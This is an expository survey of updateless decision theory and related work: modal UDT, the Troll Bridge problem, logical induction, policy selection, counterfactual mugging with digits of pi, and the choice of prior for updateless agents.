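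The proof-based agent that Soares and Fallenstein describe uses the same idea. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to one of them. This protects an agent that reasons about itself, but not one that evaluates another program. If the agent looks for the best option for a program that always picks "Low" from "High", "Medium" and "Low", it can prove that the program won't pick "Medium". It can therefore prove that "Medium" would lead to the best outcome, and may recommend it over "High". In their longer paper, Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent, which is a fair question because it isn't clear what would happen if such a rock "chose" differently.

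### Modal UDT

Nobody can run an agent that needs a halting oracle, but one can sometimes calculate what it would do. Slepnev proposed a way to do this, and Fallenstein developed it in 2014. It uses provability logic, a system that treats □ as a basic symbol and leaves out the rest of arithmetic. Its characteristic axiom is Löb's theorem in a form that refers to provability throughout:

□(□P → P) → □P

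*From halting oracles to modal logic* works through a small example. The world pays 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent takes action 1 if it can prove that action 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Let A₁ stand for "the agent takes action 1" and T for "the world pays 10". The two programs then become two formulas:

- A₁ ↔ □(A₁ → T)
- T ↔ A₁

Substituting the second into the first gives A₁ ↔ □(A₁ → A₁). Since "A₁ → A₁" is trivially provable, the right-hand side is true, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.

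In this example, simple substitution was enough. The fixed-point theorem of provability logic covers the general case. If a formula defines the agent's action and mentions that action only inside a □, it has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. The agent meets this condition because it can refer to itself only through what is provable. The world program can mention the action outside a □ because it can run the agent directly.

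An ordinary program can find the solution and evaluate it. The links under *A primer on provability logic* include an implementation of modal UDT from February 2015. The problem must have finitely many actions and outcomes, and formulas of provability logic must be able to describe it. The formalism has no probabilities, and a realistic world would not fit in it.

### When modal UDT does as well as possible

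Modal UDT goes through the outcomes from best to worst, as Soares and Fallenstein's agent does, and falls back on a default action if it can prove nothing. Fallenstein proved that for every provably fair decision problem, there is a true statement φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome available to any agent if it searches for proofs from Peano arithmetic with φ as an extra axiom. A problem is provably fair if provability logic proves that any two agents that act alike get the same outcome. This notion is narrower and more exact than the fairness that Schwarz questioned in FDT.

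The simplest choice of φ is a list of what each action yields. With this list, the agent can prove that the best action leads to the best outcome, so its search stops there at the latest. Since all the axioms are true, everything the agent proves about the action it takes is true. The search therefore can't stop earlier at a better outcome, because the agent would then get an outcome better than any agent can get. It can stop at a different action for the same outcome only if that action really does lead to it.

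The result shows that this way of searching avoids spurious proofs, even though the agent is given a list of the answers. Access to the answers is not enough by itself, since in the five-and-ten problem the agent could already work out what each bill yields and still took the wrong one. A strong enough statement that arithmetic is consistent can replace the list, because such statements settle every formula of provability logic that contains no free variables. If □⊥ means "arithmetic is inconsistent", the weakest of these statements is ¬□⊥. The next is ¬□□⊥, which means that arithmetic does not prove its own inconsistency, and so on. The agent then no longer needs to know the answers, but someone has to choose a statement strong enough for the problem.

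No single choice is strong enough for all problems. For any decision theory that provability logic can describe, one can construct an "evil" problem that depends on what a follower of the theory would do in it. Any agent that does the same gets the second-best outcome, and any agent that does something else gets the best. The problem is provably fair because only the action counts, yet followers of the theory always come second. This doesn't contradict the optimality result, because adding an axiom produces a different theory, which avoids second place in the first problem but has an evil problem of its own. One can object that the rival agent wins only because it has enough computing power to work out what the first agent does, not because it has a better theory. That is a reasonable defence of UDT, but it also means that nobody can program one such agent and guarantee that it will do best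 in every fair problem.

### Troll Bridge

Changing the proof search to avoid spurious proofs doesn't solve every problem that Löb's theorem creates. In 2019, Demski published the Troll Bridge problem and credited its central results to the researcher Sam Eisenstat. An agent can stay put, for a payoff of 0, or cross a bridge, for a payoff of 10 if the bridge holds. If the agent crosses because of faulty reasoning, a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent will get −10. Formally, the troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Almost every mathematician believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which would make the bridge safe.

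The agent crosses if it can prove that crossing yields 10, and otherwise stays. Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

1. Suppose that X is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it is provable that crossing yields 10. By X, it is also provable that crossing yields −10. Together these prove that the agent doesn't cross.
3. But the agent has crossed because a certain proof exists. Arithmetic can verify that proof, so it also proves that the agent crosses. Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent.
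4. The troll then blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. So if X is provable, X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is provable.

The agent has proved that crossing leads to disaster, so unless arithmetic really is inconsistent, it stays on its side of a safe bridge.

Playing chicken doesn't help in Troll Bridge. The rule is triggered by a proof that the agent won't take some action, and in the five-and-ten problem the agent could prove that it wouldn't take the $10. In Troll Bridge, consistent axioms prove only that crossing would come with an explosion, never that the agent won't cross, so the rule never applies.

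The optimality result for modal UDT partly helps with Troll Bridge. The problem is provably fair, and the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent is a suitable extra axiom. An agent with this axiom can prove that crossing is safe, so it crosses. But if the troll checks the consistency of whatever axioms the agent uses, including the new one, the same five steps again keep the agent from crossing.

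### Why probabilities don't remove the difficulty

An agent that uses probabilities can cross without a proof that crossing is safe, as long as it expects a positive payoff from crossing. Suppose, though, that it assigns probability 1 to everything Peano arithmetic proves and judges crossing by the payoff it expects given that it crosses.

If X is provable and arithmetic is consistent, this agent is certain of X, so it expects −10 from crossing and does not cross. So if X is provable and the agent crosses, arithmetic is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. As before, this means that X is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. Even if the agent thinks arithmetic is overwhelmingly likely to be consistent, it treats its own crossing as conclusive evidence that arithmetic is inconsistent.

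A similar problem affects any agent that evaluates unlikely actions by conditioning on them. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had damaged it. If it supposes that it takes the best action, it infers that it is damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset. The agent therefore judges the best action to be bad because of what would have caused it, even if its consequences are good.

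If the agent occasionally crossed at random, crossing would no longer imply inconsistency, and the argument would fail at that step. But the troll can preserve the argument by also blowing up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. Every crossing the agent makes then ends in an explosion, which confirms its fear, and it never learns that a deliberate crossing would have been safe.

Playing chicken is also hard to adapt to probabilities. The natural version has the agent take any action to which it assigns probability 0. Benson-Tilsen notes that in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this may only force the probability of such actions to be infinitesimal, meaning more than 0 but smaller than any positive fraction. The agent can then condition on taking the action, but nothing ensures that its inferences are sensible.

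Real agents are not certain of everything that arithmetic proves, because they haven't worked it all out. Logical induction, for example, comes to assign high probability to theorems only over time. Whether the argument applies to such a method depends on when it assigns high probability to X, so a version for agents with limited time has to be worked out more carefully than the five steps above.

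### Whether the agent is right to refuse

The refusal can be defended, although Demski treats it as a mistake. Provability logic shows that the proof-based agent crosses if and only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, so anyone who sees this agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. The agent is therefore correct about what would accompany its crossing, and its belief isn't a careless inference from a false premise. The agent also can't prove that its own reasoning is sound, and the troll punishes precisely those who cross by unsound reasoning.

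The case against refusing is that crossing a bridge can't make arithmetic inconsistent. If the agent gives inconsistency a probability of one in a million and holds that probability fixed while it considers crossing, the expected payoff of crossing is 9.99998. With the probability held fixed, staying would be better only if inconsistency were more likely than not. The agent refuses because it raises the probability to 1 when it supposes that it crosses. It resembles an evidential agent that gives up chewing gum because chewing would be evidence of a harmful gene.

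The resemblance makes the refusal to cross hard to defend for someone who thinks the evidential agent should chew. An evidential theorist can accept the refusal, but must also accept that an agent with the same evidence and a less suspicious way of reasoning crosses and collects the 10. The causal remedy is to hold fixed whatever the act doesn't cause. UDT can't do this in general, because it was meant to let an agent's choice determine some mathematical facts, such as the output of its copy. UDT would need to treat the copy's output as dependent on the choice and the consistency of arithmetic as independent of it, but proof search treats both as consequences of the agent's action.

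## Decisions under uncertainty about mathematics

An ambient agent must prove what its actions lead to. Real agents can rarely do this, so they need probabilities. Some of these must be about mathematical questions, including what the agent's own program will return and what a predictor will conclude when she analyses it.

### What ordinary probability theory leaves out

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, explain logical uncertainty with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows which program it runs can still be unsure of the output. She may not know the input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss she didn't see, and then she has to look to find out. Or she may know everything about the machine but not have done the calculation, perhaps because the program outputs whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. This second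 kind of uncertainty is logical, and she can resolve it just by thinking.

Probability theory can describe uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is in fact a 7. In standard logic, every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. Anyone who follows the rule must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers and statisticians have known about this problem since at least 1950.

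An agent that obeyed these rules perfectly would also be certain of its own decision. This is a serious problem for an updateless agent that ranks policies by expected utility. To evaluate a policy f, it needs

P(U = u | π = f) = P(U = u and π = f) / P(π = f)

Conditioning on a policy gives zero divided by zero for every policy except the one the agent is going to choose. Soares and Fallenstein point out that UDT has this problem as soon as it uses probabilities instead of proofs. A deterministic program could return a different output only if a law of logic were broken, and they ask which law that would be and what else would change as a result.

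An agent that hasn't finished calculating doesn't yet know what it will do, so it can give every option a positive probability. This seems to avoid the problem, but the probabilities also have to be sensible, and when Soares and Fallenstein wrote, nobody had a satisfactory theory of what makes them so.

### Beliefs as market prices

Logical induction is the best-known attempt at such a theory. It treats the probability of a statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The prices change from day to day as the reasoner thinks. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, build the definition from these parts:

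- A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day.
- A deductive process is a theorem prover that publishes a growing list of theorems.
- A trader is a rule that responds to each day's prices with orders to buy and sell.
- A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. "Possible" means consistent with what the theorem prover has published so far.

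A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if, roughly, the number of steps needed to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

For example, suppose the price of a statement and the price of its negation add up to only 80 cents every day. A trader can buy one share of each daily. One of the two must pay $1, so the trader gains 20 cents a day without learning which statement is true. In a market that meets the criterion, the two prices must therefore approach a total of $1. Similarly, if a price swung up and down forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so every price must converge.

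The criterion also covers patterns that nobody has proved. If there is no efficient way to predict distant digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If the price stayed at 20 cents, a trader could sell shares in one digit after another and make an average profit of 10 cents on each.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm and prove that it produces a market of this kind for every deductive process. Roughly, it gives a growing number of traders limited budgets and sets each day's prices so that the traders' combined orders can gain almost nothing.

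A logical induction market gives a decision-maker probabilities for mathematical claims that have not been proved. The market can learn that two claims about a program's output are mutually exclusive long before anyone can run the program. It also learns to estimate its own current prices accurately without paradox, which matters for an agent whose decision depends on those prices.

However, almost all of these guarantees concern the long run, and the bounds on how long that is are poor. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and it doesn't choose which questions to think about. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues listed properties that people want from reasoning under logical uncertainty, and in the shorter paper they claim that the algorithm has the first twelve. The rest of the list includes efficiency, the ability to concentrate on claims that matter to a decision, and reasonable answers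 to questions about contradictory situations. An agent faces such a question whenever it considers an action it won't take.

### Actions the agent never takes

Garrabrant described two obstacles to building a decision theory on logical induction. It is hard to give an agent reasonable beliefs about actions it doesn't take, and hard to make it updateless about the results of calculations.

The trouble with untaken actions already appears in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose that each day an agent takes the $5 bill if that day's market expects more money given that it takes the $5 than given that it takes the $10. Otherwise it takes the $10. Now suppose one trader starts with most of the market's wealth and places two conditional bets, which are void if their condition turns out false:

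- If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5.
- If the agent takes the $10, it gets almost nothing.

No other trader has enough money to move these prices much, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's bet about the $5 is correct and its bet about the $10 is void, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. The market still satisfies the criterion, because nobody can profit from the error in a void bet.

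An inductor can avoid this trap if it immediately gives probability 1 to whatever the theorem prover publishes and keeps its other prices consistent with that. The agent can then rely on the easy proof that the $10 bill is worth $10. This doesn't help when the agent can't prove what an action yields and has to learn from experience. Making the market always assign some small probability to each action doesn't help either, because the trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10.

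Garrabrant therefore considered an agent that explores, taking each action with a small probability ε regardless of what it expects. The bets about the $10 bill are then sometimes settled, the misleading trader loses its money, and the agent takes the $10 almost every time. Exploration is dangerous if one of the actions is disastrous. Also, an action taken by chance may have different consequences from the same action taken on purpose.

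This matters when somebody predicts the agent's choice. Suppose that, besides the bill, the agent receives a bonus of $100 times the market's probability that it will take the $5. An agent that reliably took the $5 would get about $105, and one that reliably took the $10 would get about $10. But the agent's choices are unpredictable when it explores, so the bonus is the same whichever bill it then picks. From these trials the agent learns that the $10 bill is worth $5 more, so it settles on taking the $10 and loses the bonus.

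If the predictor were much more powerful and could foresee the exploration, the bonus would rise whenever the agent was about to take the $5 as exploration, and the agent would learn to take the $5. Exploration therefore works with a predictor far stronger than the agent but fails with one of equal strength, even though both reward the same disposition.

### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

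The obstacle concerning updatelessness would remain even if agents had perfect beliefs about untaken actions. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, she asks for $100. If it is even, she pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid on finding it odd. Let q be the probability the agent gives to "even" when it evaluates its policies. A policy of paying is then worth

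10,000q − 100(1 − q) = 10,100q − 100

so the agent should pay if q is above 1/101. With a coin, an updateless agent uses its prior and sets q at 1/2. With the digit, it isn't clear what q should be. If the digit is odd and the agent's prior obeys the laws of probability, q was zero all along, and even UDT 1.1 refuses to pay. An agent that hasn't yet done the calculation puts q at 1/2 and would gladly commit itself to paying.

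After a coin lands tails, we can describe a consistent world where it landed heads. But if a digit of pi is odd, there is no consistent world where it is even, so the branch in which the agent would have received $10,000 is mathematically impossible. The predictor can still forecast what the agent would do if told the wrong digit, but the agent must then care about payments in a situation that contradicts arithmetic.

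A Bayesian agent's beliefs consist of a prior and a list of observations, so it can be updateless by leaving out the observations. A logical inductor's later prices result from trading, not from conditioning its early prices on new theorems, so the agent has no prior to go back to.

Garrabrant's own example repeats the choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill every day. The agent knows that day's bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but a powerful predictor doesn't. When the bit is 1, the agent also receives up to $100, depending on how confident the predictor is that it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1, which pays $5 or $110, an average of $57.50. But the agent gets no bonus when the bit is 0, and when the bit is 1 it can't affect what it would have done on 0, so it learns to take the $10 every time and averages $10.

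Garrabrant argues that such cases are common in ordinary life. People keep quiet even when they have nothing to hide, and poker players play weak and strong hands the same way, for the same reason that Alice hides her Low cards.

### An agent that can compute the prediction

In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is better at reasoning than the agent. The computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed a case called "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Before choosing, the agent runs the predictor's calculation and learns whether the opaque box is full. It then treats the prediction as fixed, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the prediction is.

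The predictor can't run the agent's program to the end, but she can reason about it. She sees that the agent will take both boxes whatever it discovers about her prediction, so she leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. If the agent had been unable to finish simulating her, it could have treated the prediction as dependent on its choice, taken one box and received $1,000,000.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes Slepnev's formal model of a Newcomb problem in which the agent can predict the predictor. The agent has more computing power, so it can find the prediction by simulating the predictor. The predictor has stronger axioms, which prove that the agent's axioms are sound, much as set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is sound. The predictor can therefore work out what the agent will do without running it.

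Soares and Fallenstein report another of Slepnev's examples, a game between a person and a UDT agent that can simulate her. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. The person can't simulate the agent, but she has heard that it predicts people well, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this, and its best reply is 1. In both games the agent would do better if it couldn't predict the other side.

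The agent loses because it lets its knowledge of the prediction determine its choice, and the other side can tell that it will. The knowledge isn't harmful in itself. The agent needs a way to decide how to use the result of a calculation before it has the result.

### Averaging over a sequence of problems

Demski's first attempt at this, *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, assumes a solution to the problem of untaken actions. He imagines a trusted formal system that correctly gives what the agent would have earned by following a different strategy. This assumption removes the five-and-ten problem but doesn't resolve counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. If the digit is odd, the correct result for paying is that the agent loses $100, since paying won't make the digit even.

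Demski's agent therefore judges strategies by how they do across many problems. It starts with a finite set of strategies and an infinite sequence of decision problems, such as muggings that use successive digits of pi. At each problem it does the following:

1. It uses the trusted system to calculate the average payoff that each strategy would have earned over the problems so far.
2. If some strategy's average beats that of its present strategy by more than a fixed margin ε, it switches to the best one.
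3. It acts on the strategy it now holds.

If about half the digits are even, paying earns an average of $4,950 and refusing earns nothing, so the agent pays even after calculating that the present digit is odd. Demski proves that the agent's long-run average comes within ε of that of the best strategy in the set. The proof assumes that each strategy's average converges and that the effects of early mistakes eventually fade. If a single early decision matters forever, the agent ignores this when making it.

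Demski himself identifies a deeper weakness. The agent's decision depends on which other problems the sequence includes. If the sequence includes only the digits that turn out to be odd, paying loses an average of $100, so the agent refuses, even though it faces the same demand about the same digit as before. The choice of sequence plays the role that a prior plays in UDT, and the theory doesn't specify which sequence is right.

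### Choosing a policy at an early stage

Later in 2017, Demski proposed a method that needs neither a sequence of this kind nor a ready-made notion of logical counterfactual. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), the agent runs a logical inductor for a short time, uses its beliefs at that stage to choose a policy, and then keeps thinking. If the agent acts on day n, it chooses the policy on a much earlier day m = f(n):

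choose the p that maximises Eₘ(U | policy = p), then do what p prescribes given the prices of day n

Eₘ is the expected value calculated from the market prices of day m. If f(n) is the logarithm of n to base 2 and the agent acts on day 1,000,000, it chooses its policy on about day 20. The policy is a program that takes the later prices as input, so the agent can still use what it learns in between. For example, it can choose the policy of taking whichever action looks best on day n. The agent also tries random policies occasionally, which gives it evidence about policies it wouldn't otherwise choose and avoids the five-and-ten problem.

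In counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, the agent pays as long as the market's prices on day f(n) don't yet predict the digit. Each outcome of the bet then has probability 1/2, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950.

In "agent simulates predictor", the agent chooses its policy on day f(n), the predictor makes her forecast with the reasoning power of some later day g(n), and the agent acts on day n. If f(n) is early enough compared with g(n), the predictor can work out which policy the agent chose. On day f(n), the agent believes that the contents of the box depend on its policy, so it commits to taking one box. By day n it knows what she predicted, but it follows its policy and takes one box anyway. If she fills the box whenever she is at least 95% sure that the agent will take one box, the agent does slightly better by committing to take one box just over 95% of the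 time, for an expected payoff of about $1,000,050.

The policy this method selects depends on what the agent knows at the start. In another of Demski's examples, someone examines an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will plant flowers. The agent finds planting flowers costly but prefers it to never existing. If the agent doesn't yet know on day f(n) whether it will exist, it chooses to plant them. But if its axioms describe the agent itself, it may infer its own existence before choosing a policy, and then it has no reason to plant them.

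The method doesn't solve Troll Bridge, because the agent eventually finds the argument against crossing, however slowly f grows. It also commits the agent to its early choice. A clever policy may involve working out what other policies would do and copying the better ones, but the agent isn't guaranteed to have chosen a clever policy. Demski called the approach "just a dirty trick", though one that handles more problems than its rivals.

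### How early to choose

The agent has to choose its policy after its beliefs have become reasonable but before it learns whatever it is meant to ignore. If it chooses earlier, the policy covers more cases, because the agent doesn't yet know the results of even fairly easy calculations. But it then acts on worse beliefs, and may make sacrifices for possibilities that a little more thought would have ruled out. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, not a defect of the method, but he objects that the theory doesn't specify where to strike the balance.

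Readers of Demski's post suggested ways around this problem. Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the beginning and commit itself as soon as it found one. Demski answered that the market's first beliefs are too poor for the agent to recognise a mugging. Richard Ngo proposed adding an earlier stage, f(f(n)), at which the agent would decide how to use its beliefs from day f(n). Martín Soto replied that extra stages may help in particular cases, but the agent will still make silly decisions at the earliest stage if that stage is too early, and will know too much if it is too late. He thinks there can't be a general solution, because the agent would need to know in advance which information to take into account, and it could know this only by luck or by having already thought about everything.

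Soto argues persuasively that no rule works for every agent in every world. Some choice of f may still work well in the kind of world we live in, and Soto himself thinks we should look for one that does.

Demski came to think the difficulty went deeper than the choice of f, arguing in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) that thinking longer is itself a kind of updating. An agent following UDT should not update, but one that hardly thinks will choose badly. A variant called UDT 2 lets the agent decide as it goes how long to think before it settles on a policy. For this to work, the agent's early beliefs must at least reflect how unreliable they are, so that it doesn't commit too soon. Logical induction guarantees almost nothing about beliefs this early. Ideally, early beliefs would allow for everything that later calculations might show, so that the agent could plan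 a response to each result, but Demski knew of no method that produces such beliefs.

Demski still thought it wise to be updateless about empirical facts such as coin tosses, but no longer thought it made sense for logical facts. He was uncomfortable with treating the two so differently, because a coin toss can be either. An agent that knew exactly how the coin left the predictor's hand could in principle calculate how it would land, so the result would be a logical fact that the agent hadn't yet worked out. For an agent without that information, the result would be an empirical fact. It would be strange if this difference alone decided whether the agent should pay.

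He suggested that an agent might instead learn to be updateless. It would start without a fixed prior it had to respect, and its designers would look for learning methods that come to handle correctly the cases that UDT gets right. He offered this as a research direction, not a worked-out theory.

### Conditioning or changing a graph

Policy selection conditions on the agent's policy, as Dai's formulas do, whereas FDT changes a graph. Dai hopes that an agent with suitable probabilities for mathematical statements will not need a graph.

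Yudkowsky's two calculators show how this might work. If the engineer hasn't yet multiplied 123 by 456 and conditions on 56,089 appearing on Mars, she expects 56,089 on Venus too. Nobody has to draw an arrow from the product to the displays, because her beliefs already connect them. But the method works only until the agent notices that what it supposes is impossible. Once the engineer notices that 3 × 6 ends in an 8, she knows that the product can't end in a 9 and can no longer condition on 56,089.

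The graph doesn't have this problem, because an agent can set a node to a value even if it knows that the node has a different one. The difficulty is constructing the graph. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could recognise its own algorithm in a program written in another language or deliberately disguised. Finding every copy wouldn't be enough. An opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time, and the opposite otherwise, isn't a copy, but the graph would need a node for the opponent that depends on both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness. The graph would also have to show how the agent's choices influence those of people who may act on a rough idea of how the agent behaves.

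An updateless agent avoids some of the confusion between evidence and influence that conditioning has a reputation for. In a problem that Soares and Fallenstein call evidential blackmail, there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost an agent $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is coming and predicts whether the agent would pay her. If there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and it wouldn't, she sends a letter that explains all this and asks for $100 million.

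An evidential agent that gets the letter reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal, and if it refuses, there is one. It prefers to lose $100 million, so it pays. An updateless agent conditions on its whole policy:

| Policy on getting the letter | When the letter comes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | If there is no scandal (99.6%) | $100.2 million |
| Refuse | If there is a scandal (0.4%) | $0.6 million |

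The scandal is equally likely under either policy, so the agent refuses, as it would if it used a graph. Conditioning can still give the wrong answer when the agent's policy is itself evidence of something harmful, as in the chewing-gum problem. In such cases, only an agent that uses the graph reliably ignores the correlation.

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski also doubts that there is one correct logical counterfactual to discover. Someone outside a decision problem can put different agents into it and compare the results, but an agent inside the problem can't, because from its point of view there is only the way things are. He worries that the word "counterfactual" lets theorists assume whatever answers they want and put off defining the term. An agent that conditions from an early stage of reasoning can make something like the outsider's comparison, but the comparison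 differs from stage to stage, and none is uniquely correct.

If he is right, the search for a theory of logical counterfactuals is partly misdirected, and the unsolved problem is instead how to choose the stage. A defender of FDT can reply that people make sensible judgements about what depends on what, even when they know the result of a calculation, and that a theory should explain those judgements.

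Nobody has yet produced an account of logical counterfactuals that both sides accept. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that no satisfactory formalisation existed. The 2025 paper on trust by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport doesn't supply one, because it conditions on the agent's answers.

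## The choice of prior and the problem of learning

When an agent chooses its policy determines which mathematical beliefs it acts on, and the same problem arises for its other beliefs. An agent that updates can start with a poor prior and recover, because the evidence eventually outweighs it. UDT keeps ranking policies by the prior regardless of what the agent observes, so a mistake in the prior can keep leading to worse results for as long as the agent exists.

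### One coin, many payments

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) shows this by repeating counterfactual mugging. The coin lands tails and the agent pays its $100. A week later the predictor asks for another $100 because of the same toss, and explains that she will ask every week, forever. Had the coin landed heads, she would have simulated the agent's behaviour after tails and paid $10,000 in every week in which the simulated agent gave up $100.

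Suppose the agent values every dollar equally but discounts later weeks at a constant rate, which keeps the totals finite. If the discount factors add up to D, always paying is worth $4,950 × D before the toss, always refusing is worth nothing, and paying only in some weeks is worth something in between. A UDT agent therefore treats the repeated problem like the single one and always pays. After 100 weeks it has lost $10,000, and the calculation still favours paying as strongly as on the first day.

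Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay once would feel like fools by then. For anyone who wouldn't feel foolish, he replaces the coin with a binary digit of a mathematical constant, so the agent pays every week for the sake of a world that could never have existed.

This feeling doesn't show where the mistake is. A convinced updateless theorist will say that the hundredth payment is no worse than the first, and an opponent can agree and conclude that the agent should have refused from the start. The example is more useful as a test of learning. If the predictor tossed a new coin each week, agents that pay would receive $10,000 about half the time, and an agent could learn from experience that paying is profitable. With a single coin, the agent experiences only losses, and under UDT those losses never count against paying.

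### Lizard World

People usually describe counterfactual mugging as if the agent's prior matched the story, with a fair coin and an honest predictor. A real agent would have to learn that it was in such a situation. Demski points out that even if it has gathered plenty of evidence for this, something else in its prior may outweigh the mugging.

Suppose the prior gave the agent an even chance of being on Earth or in Lizard World, where the inhabitants admire updating. They reward any agent whose policy, apart from its response to this reward, is the one an updateful theory would choose. The agent can see that it is on Earth. A policy of paying the mugger is worth $4,950 on Earth but forfeits the lizards' reward. Because the two worlds have equal weight, the agent refuses to pay if the reward is above $4,950. The lizards' offer is itself a counterfactual mugging, and the agent accepts it for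 the same reason it would otherwise have paid the mugger on Earth.

Lizard World's prior probability need not be near one half. At one in a million, a reward of about $5 billion has the same effect. A designer can't simply leave such worlds out, because an agent needs a broad prior to learn, since it can never come to believe in a world to which it gave no probability. A broad prior such as the universal distribution gives some weight to a vast number of strange worlds, any of which might reward or punish what the agent does here. An updateful agent stops caring about these worlds once it sees where it is, but they continue to influence an updateless agent's choices unless their rewards and punishments cancel out.

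### Facing facts eventually

Demski's Eventual Learning condition is one possible remedy. Let Pₙ be the prior P₀ updated on everything the agent has observed by time n. At time t, the agent follows UDT with P_f(t) in place of P₀, where f(t) may lag far behind t but must grow without limit. The agent is then updateless about recent events but eventually updates on everything it observes.

For example, suppose an agent always uses the beliefs it would have held a year earlier, and uses its original prior during its first year. In the repeated mugging it pays 52 times, for a total of $5,200, and then refuses, because by then the beliefs it uses include that the coin landed tails. If the predictor tosses a new coin each week, the agent keeps paying, since year-old beliefs never include the latest toss. The condition doesn't specify the lag, so an agent with no lag also satisfies it, although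 that agent is completely updateful.

A stricter condition, which Demski calls Learning-UDT, requires that for every n there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are best according to Pₙ. This can't hold in the repeated mugging, where paying forever is best according to the beliefs from before the toss but refusing forever is best according to those from after it. An agent could satisfy the condition only if its prior ruled out worlds in which one branch stays linked to another permanently. Demski leaves open whether such a prior could still be rich enough to learn from.

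Demski has an imaginary critic object to both routes. An agent that eventually updates is dynamically inconsistent. Before the toss, the agent with the one-year lag would rather commit itself to paying forever, and it would rewrite itself to do so if it could. An agent whose prior rules out permanent links is consistent, but physics seems to allow a predictor who returns every week, so the designer has built a delusion into the agent. Demski replied to the first objection that nobody had proved that UDT agents avoid rewriting themselves either. The theorems he and his colleagues published the following year only partly settle this, because they assume either that the agent decides everything at once or that it already trusts its later decisions. He also expects an agent with a broad, ignorant prior to want to change itself, since it can notice the learning problem as easily as we can.

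### How far back the prior should reach

UDT tells an agent to act as if it had made every commitment that would have looked good at some earlier time. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Wyeth (2025) asks which time this should be. After a week of conversations with people who work on UDT, Wyeth found that they didn't agree.

One answer is that the agent should choose its policy from the earliest possible standpoint, even one before it existed. Somebody may have studied its code before deciding whether to create it, and the agent might want its policy to suit that person. But from such an early standpoint, the agent knows only what pure reason can establish about the universe. Wyeth doubts that any prior short of near-perfect knowledge of our universe would be safe to use this way. The standpoint makes more sense if every mathematical structure exists, as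 in the multiverse that Dai recommended as a default, because the agent would then be trying to do well across all of them. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe in that multiverse, and expects agents that care about all of it to lose out in any given universe to agents that care only about that one.

The agent could instead go back only to its creation, or to a slightly later time when it knew the basic facts about the world. But then it could have committed itself at that time, and UDT would seem to add nothing. Wyeth answers that no real agent can think through every possible commitment when it is created. UDT lets the agent work out later what it should have committed to, so the theory is partly about limited computing power.

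Wyeth thinks this makes the problem much worse. An agent with limited computing power starts out with beliefs about mathematics as well as about the world, and some of them will be wrong. If it is updateless about mathematics too, one early error may make it follow a bad strategy forever. For example, Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as prime in 1644, and nobody proved it composite until 1876. Suppose an agent at first thinks this number is 90% likely to be prime, then finds its factors. A predictor asks it for $100 and says that if the number had been prime, she would have paid $20 to an agent that would pay on finding it composite. By the agent's early beliefs, paying is worth 0.9 × $20 − 0.1 × $100 = $8. The agent therefore pays every time she asks, and Wyeth would not build a robot that way.

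Wyeth's alternative is close to what Stastny called Son of EDT. An evidential agent uses everything it now knows to choose a policy for the future and binds itself to it. It does well in any Newcomb-like problem it foresees. Wyeth expects it to do about as well as an updateless agent in practice, except perhaps in problems that involve how it was created.

This agent can run into the same problem, because it might start rewriting itself at the moment of its creation, when it knows almost nothing. Wyeth thinks the danger is smaller than under UDT, because the agent can use whatever mathematics it knows at each modification and may have to do a lot of mathematics before it sees any reason to modify itself. However, EDT doesn't tile, so the agent may go through a series of increasingly obscure modifications and end up with a policy that looks incomprehensible. Wyeth suspects that people could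 still understand the policy and analyse what it does in the problems they care about, even if it weren't a unified theory of rationality.

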